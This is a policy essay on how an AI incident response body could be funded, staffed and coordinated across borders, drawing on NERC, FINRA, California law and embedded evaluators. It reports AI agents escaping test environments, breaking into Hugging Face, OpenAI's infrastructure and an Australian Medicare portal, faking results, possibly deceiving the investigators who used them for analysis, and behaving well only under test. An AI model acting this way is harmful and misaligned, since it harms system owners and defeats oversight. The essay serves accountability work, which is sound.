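NERC's budget, now more than $100 million a year, comes from a levy that it divides among power companies according to how much electricity their customers use. A company can't withhold its share in response to a fine. Companies still have considerable influence over the standards, because they vote on drafts and a draft normally needs a two-thirds majority. If FERC has ordered a standard and the companies keep voting it down, NERC's board can bypass them.

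The law allows penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day, but actual fines are usually far smaller. In 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty, then its largest, against a company with 127 cybersecurity violations, or about $79,000 each. The filing didn't name the company, but reporters identified it as Duke Energy. The following year FERC and NERC staff decided to keep such filings entirely confidential because the details could help attackers. Confidentiality may be right for the grid, but it prevents outsiders from judging whether the penalties are adequate. An AI regulator could also argue that publishing details of jailbreaks would help attackers.

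### The wall around the electricity ISAC

NERC also runs the industry's information sharing and analysis centre, the E-ISAC. The same organisation therefore asks companies to describe their security problems and fines them for breaking security rules. To keep the two jobs apart, NERC adopted a code of conduct that forbids E-ISAC staff from telling enforcement staff about possible violations. Enforcement staff also can't use the centre's database. But both groups answer to the same chief executive and board, and the separation depends mainly on NERC's own policies, which the board could change.

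The evidence on whether the wall persuades companies to share is mixed. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reported in 2014 that the centre's connection to NERC still made some companies wary. The centre nevertheless receives many reports of some kinds, including about 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and other physical incidents in 2023. Nobody seems to have isolated the wall's effect, which would be hard because the centre's staff, budget and membership grew over the same period.

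Companies reported no cyber incidents under NERC's compulsory reporting rule in 2015 or 2016, although a Homeland Security team responded to 59 incidents at energy companies in 2016 alone. Some of those companies would have been outside NERC's jurisdiction, but the main problem was that the rule covered only incidents that had compromised or disrupted a task needed for reliability. FERC ordered a wider definition in 2018. Since 2021 companies have also had to report attempted break-ins to the E-ISAC and Homeland Security by the end of the next day, and they must report an actual compromise within one hour. The American state laws on AI define reportable incidents as narrowly as NERC's old rule did.

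Reports of physical attacks are a poor guide to how AI developers would behave, because a shooting at a substation doesn't embarrass the power company. A control incident is more like a hacked control system, which may reveal that the company broke a rule. A wall like NERC's would therefore have to reassure developers about the kind of report that power companies have most reason to withhold. It would also hide sources less well, since an enforcement officer could guess who sent an anonymous warning more easily among six developers than among the well over a thousand organisations that NERC oversees.

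### FINRA's money and its critics

In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to regulate themselves under SEC supervision. Two older regulators merged to form FINRA in 2007, and it now oversees about 3,300 firms. Almost any firm that sells securities to the public has to join and pay fees that depend on its revenue, staff and trading.

FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which came to about $88 million in 2023, less than a tenth of its revenue. Keeping fines gives a regulator a reason to find violations. To address this, FINRA doesn't use the money for staff pay, requires its board to approve how it is spent, and publishes a yearly account of the spending, most of which goes to technology and education. An incident body should go further and keep no fines, because companies would otherwise suspect it of searching their reports for violations to raise revenue.

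Some critics find FINRA too soft. Allen Stanford, a Texas financier, sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a brokerage that FINRA's predecessor regulated. A review that FINRA's board commissioned in 2009 found that staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. They did little, partly because they were unsure whether certificates from an offshore bank were securities and therefore within their authority. An AI regulator whose rules covered only models on sale could easily dismiss a warning about an agent still in testing for a similar reason.

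Others find FINRA too closed. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that it had drifted away from self-regulation without becoming properly accountable to the public. Freedom-of-information law doesn't cover it. Its public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reports concern about "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board's priorities change as a result. Public seats on an AI board would be hard to fill with people who understand the models and have no ties to a developer.

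Supervision has also failed to prevent price-fixing. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed commissions, with the SEC's knowledge, until May 1975. That year the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the practice because the SEC had authority over it. The AI companies would want the same immunity. According to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026), even a body set up voluntarily by the industry would need a law, partly to protect the companies from accusations of collusion. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed the body in July, has suggested that it might also start a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which rivals would find it hard to agree on without legal protection.

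### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private organisation. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the organisation must remain subordinate to a government agency. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington applied the doctrine to FINRA.

A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah broker, expelled over its treatment of customers and told it to stop that conduct. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of disobeying the order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the case, and would probably have put Alpine out of business by then, because brokers that serve the public must belong to FINRA. The court held that Alpine was likely to win on this point and that FINRA couldn't expel it until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time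 to request a review ran out, but it let the proceeding continue. One judge would have gone further against FINRA. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

FINRA's ordinary fines are less vulnerable to legal challenge because an appeal to the SEC generally suspends them. For AI, the ruling would matter most for the power to keep a model off the market. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a plan in which developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Refusing to approve a model would be much like expelling its developer, at least if the company had one main product, so the supervising agency would probably need to confirm the refusal before it took effect. A court might protect a product less if it had never been on sale.

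An emergency order to switch off a running agent would be harder still. If the agency must approve the order first, it needs someone who can decide within an hour. Without that approval, the developer could argue that the order is unconstitutional. An incident body that only receives reports, warns people and publishes findings avoids this problem because it doesn't compel anyone.

### The White House accord

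President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including safeguards against unintended hacking
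- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

The accord names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own examiner and presumably pays it. The same arrangement went wrong with Gujarat's pollution auditors. The findings go to the company's own board. None of the four layers provides for notifying the government, other developers or the owner of a system that an agent has broken into.

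MeriTalk reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the SI Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement. But the accord gives officials no power to inspect, and Kupor pointed instead to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, but only if a company had plainly failed to do what it said, and "independent" and "operating as intended" can be interpreted in many ways.

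The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord leaves room for a legal basis later: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The accord's main advantage is speed. Its auditors are due by the end of 2026, three months after the signing, and Congress would struggle to pass a law in that time.

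### California's two laws

California's SB 813, signed into law on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), nobody has to hire one in order to develop or run a model. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a developer unhappy with its report can still hire a different verifier the next year.

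An earlier draft came much closer to creating a self-regulator. According to the record of amendments in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private organisations for three years at a time to certify models and withdraw certificates. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Developers would have had good reason to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers removed the presumption, and under the enacted law an audit is only relevant evidence, so a developer gains little from hiring a designated verifier apart from a better reputation.

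The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, California's law on frontier models, requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. An auditor who checks those safeguards for a developer under the White House accord might therefore have to register in California.

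Registered auditors can't examine their own work, and their staff can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. No one who worked on the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months can take part. A draft of the law also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version doesn't. Accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. Members of the public and the auditor's employees can report misconduct. The state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the attorney general after giving it a chance to fix the problem.

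The audit report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. An auditor who discovers that an agent escaped must tell the developer and keep the records for ten years. Unless another law requires a report, the public may never hear of the escape. The table compares the accord and the California laws with the two established self-regulators.

| | NERC | FINRA | White House accord | California's two laws |
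| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Federal law of 2005 | Federal law of 1938 | None | State laws of 2026 |
| Supervisor | FERC | SEC | None | Government Operations Agency, over auditors only |
| Who sets the rules | NERC, with FERC's approval | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | The companies | The agency, for auditors |
| Who pays | Power companies, through a levy | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Presumably each company | The audited company, for its audit |
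| Penalty for a firm that fails | Fines | Fines, suspension or expulsion | None | None; auditors can lose their registration |

### What AI lacks

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers, led by Scott Singer, on how to carry out laws like SB 53. It favours letting developers, who have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It finds that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the state office that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

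Checking a developer's claims requires agreed standards, and there are few. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that models outgrow the tests, that nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and that a certificate is of little use once the system has changed. Nobody can measure whether an agent will try to leave its test environment the way they can measure whether a tree is too close to a power line. Rules on incidents would be easier to write, because an inspector who can't measure dangerous capabilities can still establish whether a developer kept its logs, reported within 24 hours and warned the victim. If Congress wanted an AI self-regulator, incident rules would be a sensible place to start.

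AI also has too few firms for this model. When FINRA disciplines a broker, the hearing panel normally includes people from other firms, and with more than 3,000 members it can find some who don't compete closely with the accused. In AI, every industry panellist would work for a direct rival or a major customer. If six developers had equal votes under NERC's two-thirds rule, any three could block a standard. Admitting hundreds of smaller developers would dilute the leaders' votes, but the small firms might then vote for expensive duties that applied only to the largest.

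Hassabis's plan, as Le360 describes it, would reserve board seats for independent experts and representatives of open models, which partly addresses Cohere's complaint about the largest developers writing the rules. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) that self-regulators could be part of AI regulation but never all of it, and he warns against a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

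The third gap is the lack of an expert supervisor. FERC employs engineers who can tell whether a reliability standard makes sense. A plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop would put the AI regulator under the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report in July. The plan's funding and the SEC's exact role were still undecided then, and President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The SEC knows how to supervise a private regulator but has little experience of testing models, and in July both OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately held. CAISSI has the expertise, but it has no regulatory powers and a budget of $10 million. An industry-funded regulator with NERC's budget of $100 million would employ far more specialists than CAISSI and could win most technical arguments with it.

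An AI incident response body could still borrow the levy without the rest of the self-regulatory model. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends using neutral, non-industry money to decide what "safe" means and having developers pay only for shared testing equipment. Accounting offers a different precedent. The board that writes American accounting standards depended on contributions from accounting firms and others until 2002, when Congress gave it a compulsory levy on listed companies. The board cannot punish anyone, because the SEC and a separate regulator of auditors handle enforcement.

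Congress could set up an AI incident body in the same way, funded by a fixed annual charge on frontier developers and housed in an organization that has no part in enforcement. The staff who read developers' reports would then have a different chief executive from the staff who issue fines. Such a law would still face a hostile president. Le360 reports that after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in September, Trump and several of his allies in Congress repeated that they did not want to constrain the industry.

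## Staff exchanges and dependence on developers for access

An AI incident response body funded by a compulsory levy could investigate developers without asking them for money, but it would still depend on them for people and evidence. Most people who can interpret a frontier model's logs work for a developer, used to work for one, or could easily get a job at one. The models and logs are on the developers' systems, and American law generally doesn't require a developer to let an investigator see them.

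### What studies of the revolving door have found

The movement of staff between an agency and the firms it oversees is often called the revolving door. Some of the clearest evidence that it biases decisions comes from the US patent office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) studied just over a million patent applications and traced which examiners later joined the law firms that file them. The office assigns applications almost at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't choose easy cases from a firm they would like to join.

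Patent examiners approved applications from their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than those from other firms, compared with an average grant rate of 63 per cent. The lower figure adjusts for each examiner's general leniency and each firm's general success with applications. Examiners also approved applications about 5 points more often from other firms in the same postal district as the firm that hired them, which suggests that they were lenient towards any firm that might have offered them a job. The patents they granted to future employers later received 21–27 per cent fewer citations, a rough sign of lower quality.

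The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring, and examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, while those who stayed were not. These patterns are hard to explain by admiration alone, though admiring a firm's work could lead an examiner both to approve its applications and to want to join it. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that anyone struck a deal, and they think unspoken expectations are more likely.

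*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) tested whether SEC lawyers who want a job at a private firm go easy on its clients or prosecute hard to show off their skill. Treasury & Risk (2012) covered an early version of the study, which followed 336 lawyers through civil suits between 1990 and 2007. It found that those who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC tended to be tougher, for example in referring cases to the Justice Department and naming chief executives as defendants.

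Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the study covered only cases that reached litigation. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before litigation, and a case quietly dropped at that point would not appear in the data. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) call the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

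The two findings are compatible because the patent study compares how the same examiner treated different firms, while the SEC study shows that the lawyers who left were tougher in general, but not how they treated the firms that hired them. The jobs also differ. An SEC lawyer faces a named opponent in court, where future employers can watch, while a patent examiner decides alone and few people read the file.

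An analyst who grades AI incidents in private is in much the same position as the patent examiner. If the analyst signed a published report, a tough finding could impress future employers, as it may have done for the SEC's lawyers, though nobody has tested this for AI. Analysts also have fewer potential employers than patent examiners, who can choose among hundreds of law firms. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an analyst who offends one of them loses a large share of the best-paid jobs.

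Industry can influence policy without relying on personal ambition. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, draws on interviews with 17 experts about how industry might capture American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 influence over academics and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned cultural capture, in which officials defer to people with high status in the industry, and seven mentioned influence over the media. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers.

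The interviews record the opinions of a small group, so they can't show how often each kind of influence works. They are also about making policy, not investigating incidents. A company's control over information probably matters more to an incident body than to a legislator, who can consult the company's rivals and critics. After an agent escapes, the developer may have the only complete logs.

### People who have worked on both sides

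Developers and the institutions that test their models already recruit from the same small group of people. UK AISI hired from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, and CEPA credits this hiring with helping to build companies' trust. The institute's early leaders included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to found the research centre where METR began, and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed.

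People also move from government to the developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who set up the British institute, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, though he said he would give the money to charity. None of these moves shows that anyone made a biased decision.

American law makes it a crime for officials to work on a matter that affects a company they own shares in or are negotiating a job with, unless they get a waiver. An exemption for small holdings, generally up to $15,000, covers only publicly traded shares, so it doesn't help someone who owns part of a private developer. Officials must normally also stay out of cases involving an employer they left within the past year. Britain requires civil servants to seek approval for some outside jobs for up to two years after they leave.

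Independent evaluators mostly write their own conflict-of-interest rules. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. It also refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Apollo Research has a conflict-of-interest policy too, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay for their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* adds the developer's own terms for its assessors, including conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

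### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The July attack on Hugging Face led to the best-documented outside investigation of an AI incident so far. OpenAI agreed terms with METR on 29 July, 16 days after the attack ended. METR sent two of its own staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail.

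OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what their instructions were and whether they hid their actions. Six resembled questions METR had published a day earlier as a template for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

The investigators were originally to spend two days at OpenAI. The company gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board the agents had used. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't themselves search OpenAI's systems, and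 they couldn't run the experimental model that made up about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

The later visits changed the report substantially. The investigators learned only on the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they might have published that mistake.

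The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Agents running the same model made up about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators caught their analysis agents overlooking data and inventing differences between datasets, and could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI had to switch off safety filters that initially blocked the work, and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold. An incident body could reduce this dependence by using several companies' models, or an open-weight model on its own machines.

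OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others, and say they note any other cuts that were important to their conclusions.

The investigators write in a footnote that they worried a report which went badly for OpenAI might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their "judgment calls" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their main conclusions. Investigators rarely admit this kind of pressure, and publishing it is to their credit, but readers can't tell which passages it changed. METR took no payment from OpenAI, so the pressure came from its need for access.

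METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, but its money comes mainly from donors, including foundations and UK AISI. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its listed sources include Schmidt Sciences and funding recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. These investments would matter more in an investigation of Anthropic than in one of OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents as well as OpenAI's.

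METR also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, which has opened its own case over OpenAI's disclosure of the attack. There is no sign that METR passed anything to the office, but a developer's lawyer could reasonably ask about it before giving METR access. Redwood has relied largely on philanthropic grants.

The limits on scope left large gaps, and GovAI found the same problem with such voluntary investigations in general. The report didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

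Whether the attack was part of a wider pattern has since become a more pressing question. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. California's attorney general alleges in his lawsuit that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Investigators with legal powers could have looked for such a pattern without OpenAI's agreement. But no such investigators existed in July, and the public would know much less about the attack if OpenAI had refused to cooperate.

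### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside developers, with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, partly because they feared trade secrets would reach rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

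Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted information.

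Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in that tier. The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, Accenture's AI business Faculty, has a commercial conflict of interest because Anthropic pays for its work and, according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

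OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning training run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI debug its training. ITPro reports that OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for this work, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer.

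| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | 3 people, 6 days | Transcripts and message board; not the main model | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | Similar to internal risk teams; not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
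| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; OpenAI picks the staff they interview | No redaction just because a finding is unfavourable; limits on using interviews |

The limit on interviews could matter a great deal after an incident. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But if an engineer told Apollo that managers had ignored a warning, no document recorded it, and OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

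Employees may also be reluctant to talk to outsiders. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for communicating with outside evaluators, and one says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but the dispute could make other employees more cautious either way.

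Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise because OpenAI often approves the assessors and the staff they can meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the published terms support much of this criticism. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't met the promise, but he welcomes the agreements and considers the assessors credible.

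Evaluators also increasingly need deeper access for technical reasons. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model which recognises a test may behave well during it and differently afterwards. Evaluators can partly counter this by examining the model's internal workings, which requires much more access than customers have.

Embedded evaluators could help an incident body because they would already know the developer's systems and could start work within hours. But evaluators who had spent six months inside a company might have missed the warning signs of the incident or approved the safeguards that failed. It would make sense for the body to use them as witnesses and technical guides and have other people write the findings.

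### Safeguards and what they cost

Requiring recruits to sell their shares in developers removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But it can delay hiring, because employees of private companies can often sell only when the company arranges a sale, and a recruit may have to give up future gains worth more than the new salary. Until the shares are sold, the body can keep the recruit off cases that would affect the shares' value.

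Keeping recruits away from their former employer's cases for two years deprives the body of expertise just when it needs it. If four of its 20 investigators can analyse a model's internals, and three of them came from the developer that has just had an incident, recusal would leave one specialist. As a compromise, the other three could explain how the developer's systems work but not grade the incident or edit the report, much as aviation investigators use manufacturers' experts.

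A cooling-off period before investigators can join a developer is harder to justify. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such rules can deter talented people from joining an agency, and that the prospect of a better job may make staff work harder. The rules can also be easy to get around. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) points out that the SEC's one-year ban stops former senior officials from appearing before the agency but may still let them advise clients behind the scenes.

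The body could make the ban less of a deterrent by paying people while it lasts. If its 20 investigators stay four years on average, five leave each year. Paying each of them $300,000 for a year's leave would cost up to $1.5 million annually, an eighth of the $12 million cost of the team at $600,000 per investigator. A shorter ban for junior staff, who have less influence over findings, would cost less.

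Disclosing job offers takes little effort, but the patent evidence suggests that it would come too late, since examiners favoured even firms that never hired them. Having a second investigator grade each incident independently would catch more bias. The second investigator would need time set aside, because at the patent office busy supervisors mostly approved junior examiners' work without much scrutiny, even though they were supposed to check it. If grading took two days, a second grade would add two days of staff time to each case, though urgent warnings could go out before it was done.

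The main safeguard for access is to settle the terms before an incident. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. A law or standing agreement could also require developers to preserve a model after an incident, let investigators interview staff in private and protect those staff from retaliation. Negotiating this with each developer would take months, and passing a law would probably take longer. But with terms already in place, the body would avoid a delay like the one before METR and OpenAI agreed terms in July.

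Developers are right to worry that giving investigators greater access creates a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. Secure rooms at the developer's offices would reduce the risk, but investigators would have to travel there and depend on the developer's equipment.

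Reuters reports that the companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but each evaluator would then depend on a single developer for access. An incident body has to compare failures across companies, so it would need either an exemption or separate staff for each developer, with a small central team that sees all the findings.

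Someone the developer didn't choose should rule on its requests for redactions. A retired judge with a technical adviser could decide within, say, five working days whether a passage reveals a real trade secret, and the body could publish the number of requests and rulings. Urgent warnings to other companies should not wait for a ruling, since the body can usually describe the danger without the details the developer wants to hide.

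## Hosting a body that works across borders

Embedded evaluators can watch a developer from inside its offices, but an escaped agent may enter a computer in a country whose government has no regular contact with the developer. An AI incident response body would need partners abroad who act on its warnings immediately. OpenAI had no such partner in 2026, when one of its agents broke into an Australian government website.

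### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was researching how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. When it had trouble finding the figures, it took unauthorised steps to get them, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline drawn from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, says the agent first failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, where it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password, and read non-public files.

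| Stage | Dates, Australian time | Days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

An incident body could have done little about the 54 days. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Services Australia could have noticed the intruder itself, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why its systems had not, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

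The other 38 days were avoidable. OpenAI spent 29 of them completing its internal investigation, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Fischer and Presta recount. Its email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened it nearly 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on the Tuesday. The prime minister's office heard four days after that.

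OpenAI's account also changed. In the email, the company said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. By the end of September, A News reports, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, though no individual patient records. Further checking may explain the difference, but a security team that relied on the email might not have changed its passwords. OpenAI also named three more organisations whose systems its models had accessed: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. Two of the four belong to state governments, so a warning to Australia would also have had to be passed on within the country.

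Several bodies could have passed the warning on in August. The Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that hosts the national cyber response centre, takes reports from companies around the clock and could have phoned Services Australia. In the United States, CISA already issues joint warnings with the directorate, and CAISI tests OpenAI's models and belongs to the same international network as Australia's AI Safety Institute. The European Commission's AI Office could also have passed it on, but had no obligation to tell a government outside the European Union. No law clearly required OpenAI to report a breach of an Australian statistics portal to any of these bodies, so its security team was left to choose whom to warn.

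Australia plans to require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. The review behind the decision was more cautious. Its third recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), which adds that the government has not released the review's findings. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that a bill is due next year and that a new authority will evaluate models and impose heavy penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting, and conceded that notification is currently at their discretion.

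An Australian reporting duty will help Australia if its courts can enforce it against companies across the Pacific. If other countries copy it, a developer whose agent entered systems in twelve countries would have to file twelve reports, each with its own form and deadline, while its engineers were still trying to stop the agent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach a new kind of cyber incident and an emerging global challenge. The company has promised an Australian task force with independent experts to recommend how developers and governments can coordinate better. The experts may well give good advice, but OpenAI, which reported the breach late, is convening them.

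### FIRST, the forum of response teams

Computer security teams have handled warnings from abroad for decades, mostly through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). In October 1989 the WANK worm, a self-copying program, spread through NASA's network, and response teams struggled to coordinate across organisations and time zones. They founded FIRST the next year. It now has more than 800 member teams from governments, companies and universities in over 100 countries.

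To join FIRST, a team needs two existing members to sponsor it. One of them visits to check that the team exists, has a way of handling confidential material and can answer a call. Dues are in the low thousands of dollars a year, so the budget doesn't depend much on any one member, and FIRST also earns money from conferences and sponsors. It is a US non-profit corporation with its office in North Carolina.

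FIRST also maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, which defines the colour labels that banks put on their warnings. The labels run from red to clear. In between, amber lets recipients share a message inside their organisation and with clients who need it, a stricter amber excludes clients, and green allows sharing with the wider security community. The labels are a convention, not a contract, so a team that ignores one breaks no law, but other teams will stop sending it anything useful. The labels also don't bind a court or regulator that demands the message.

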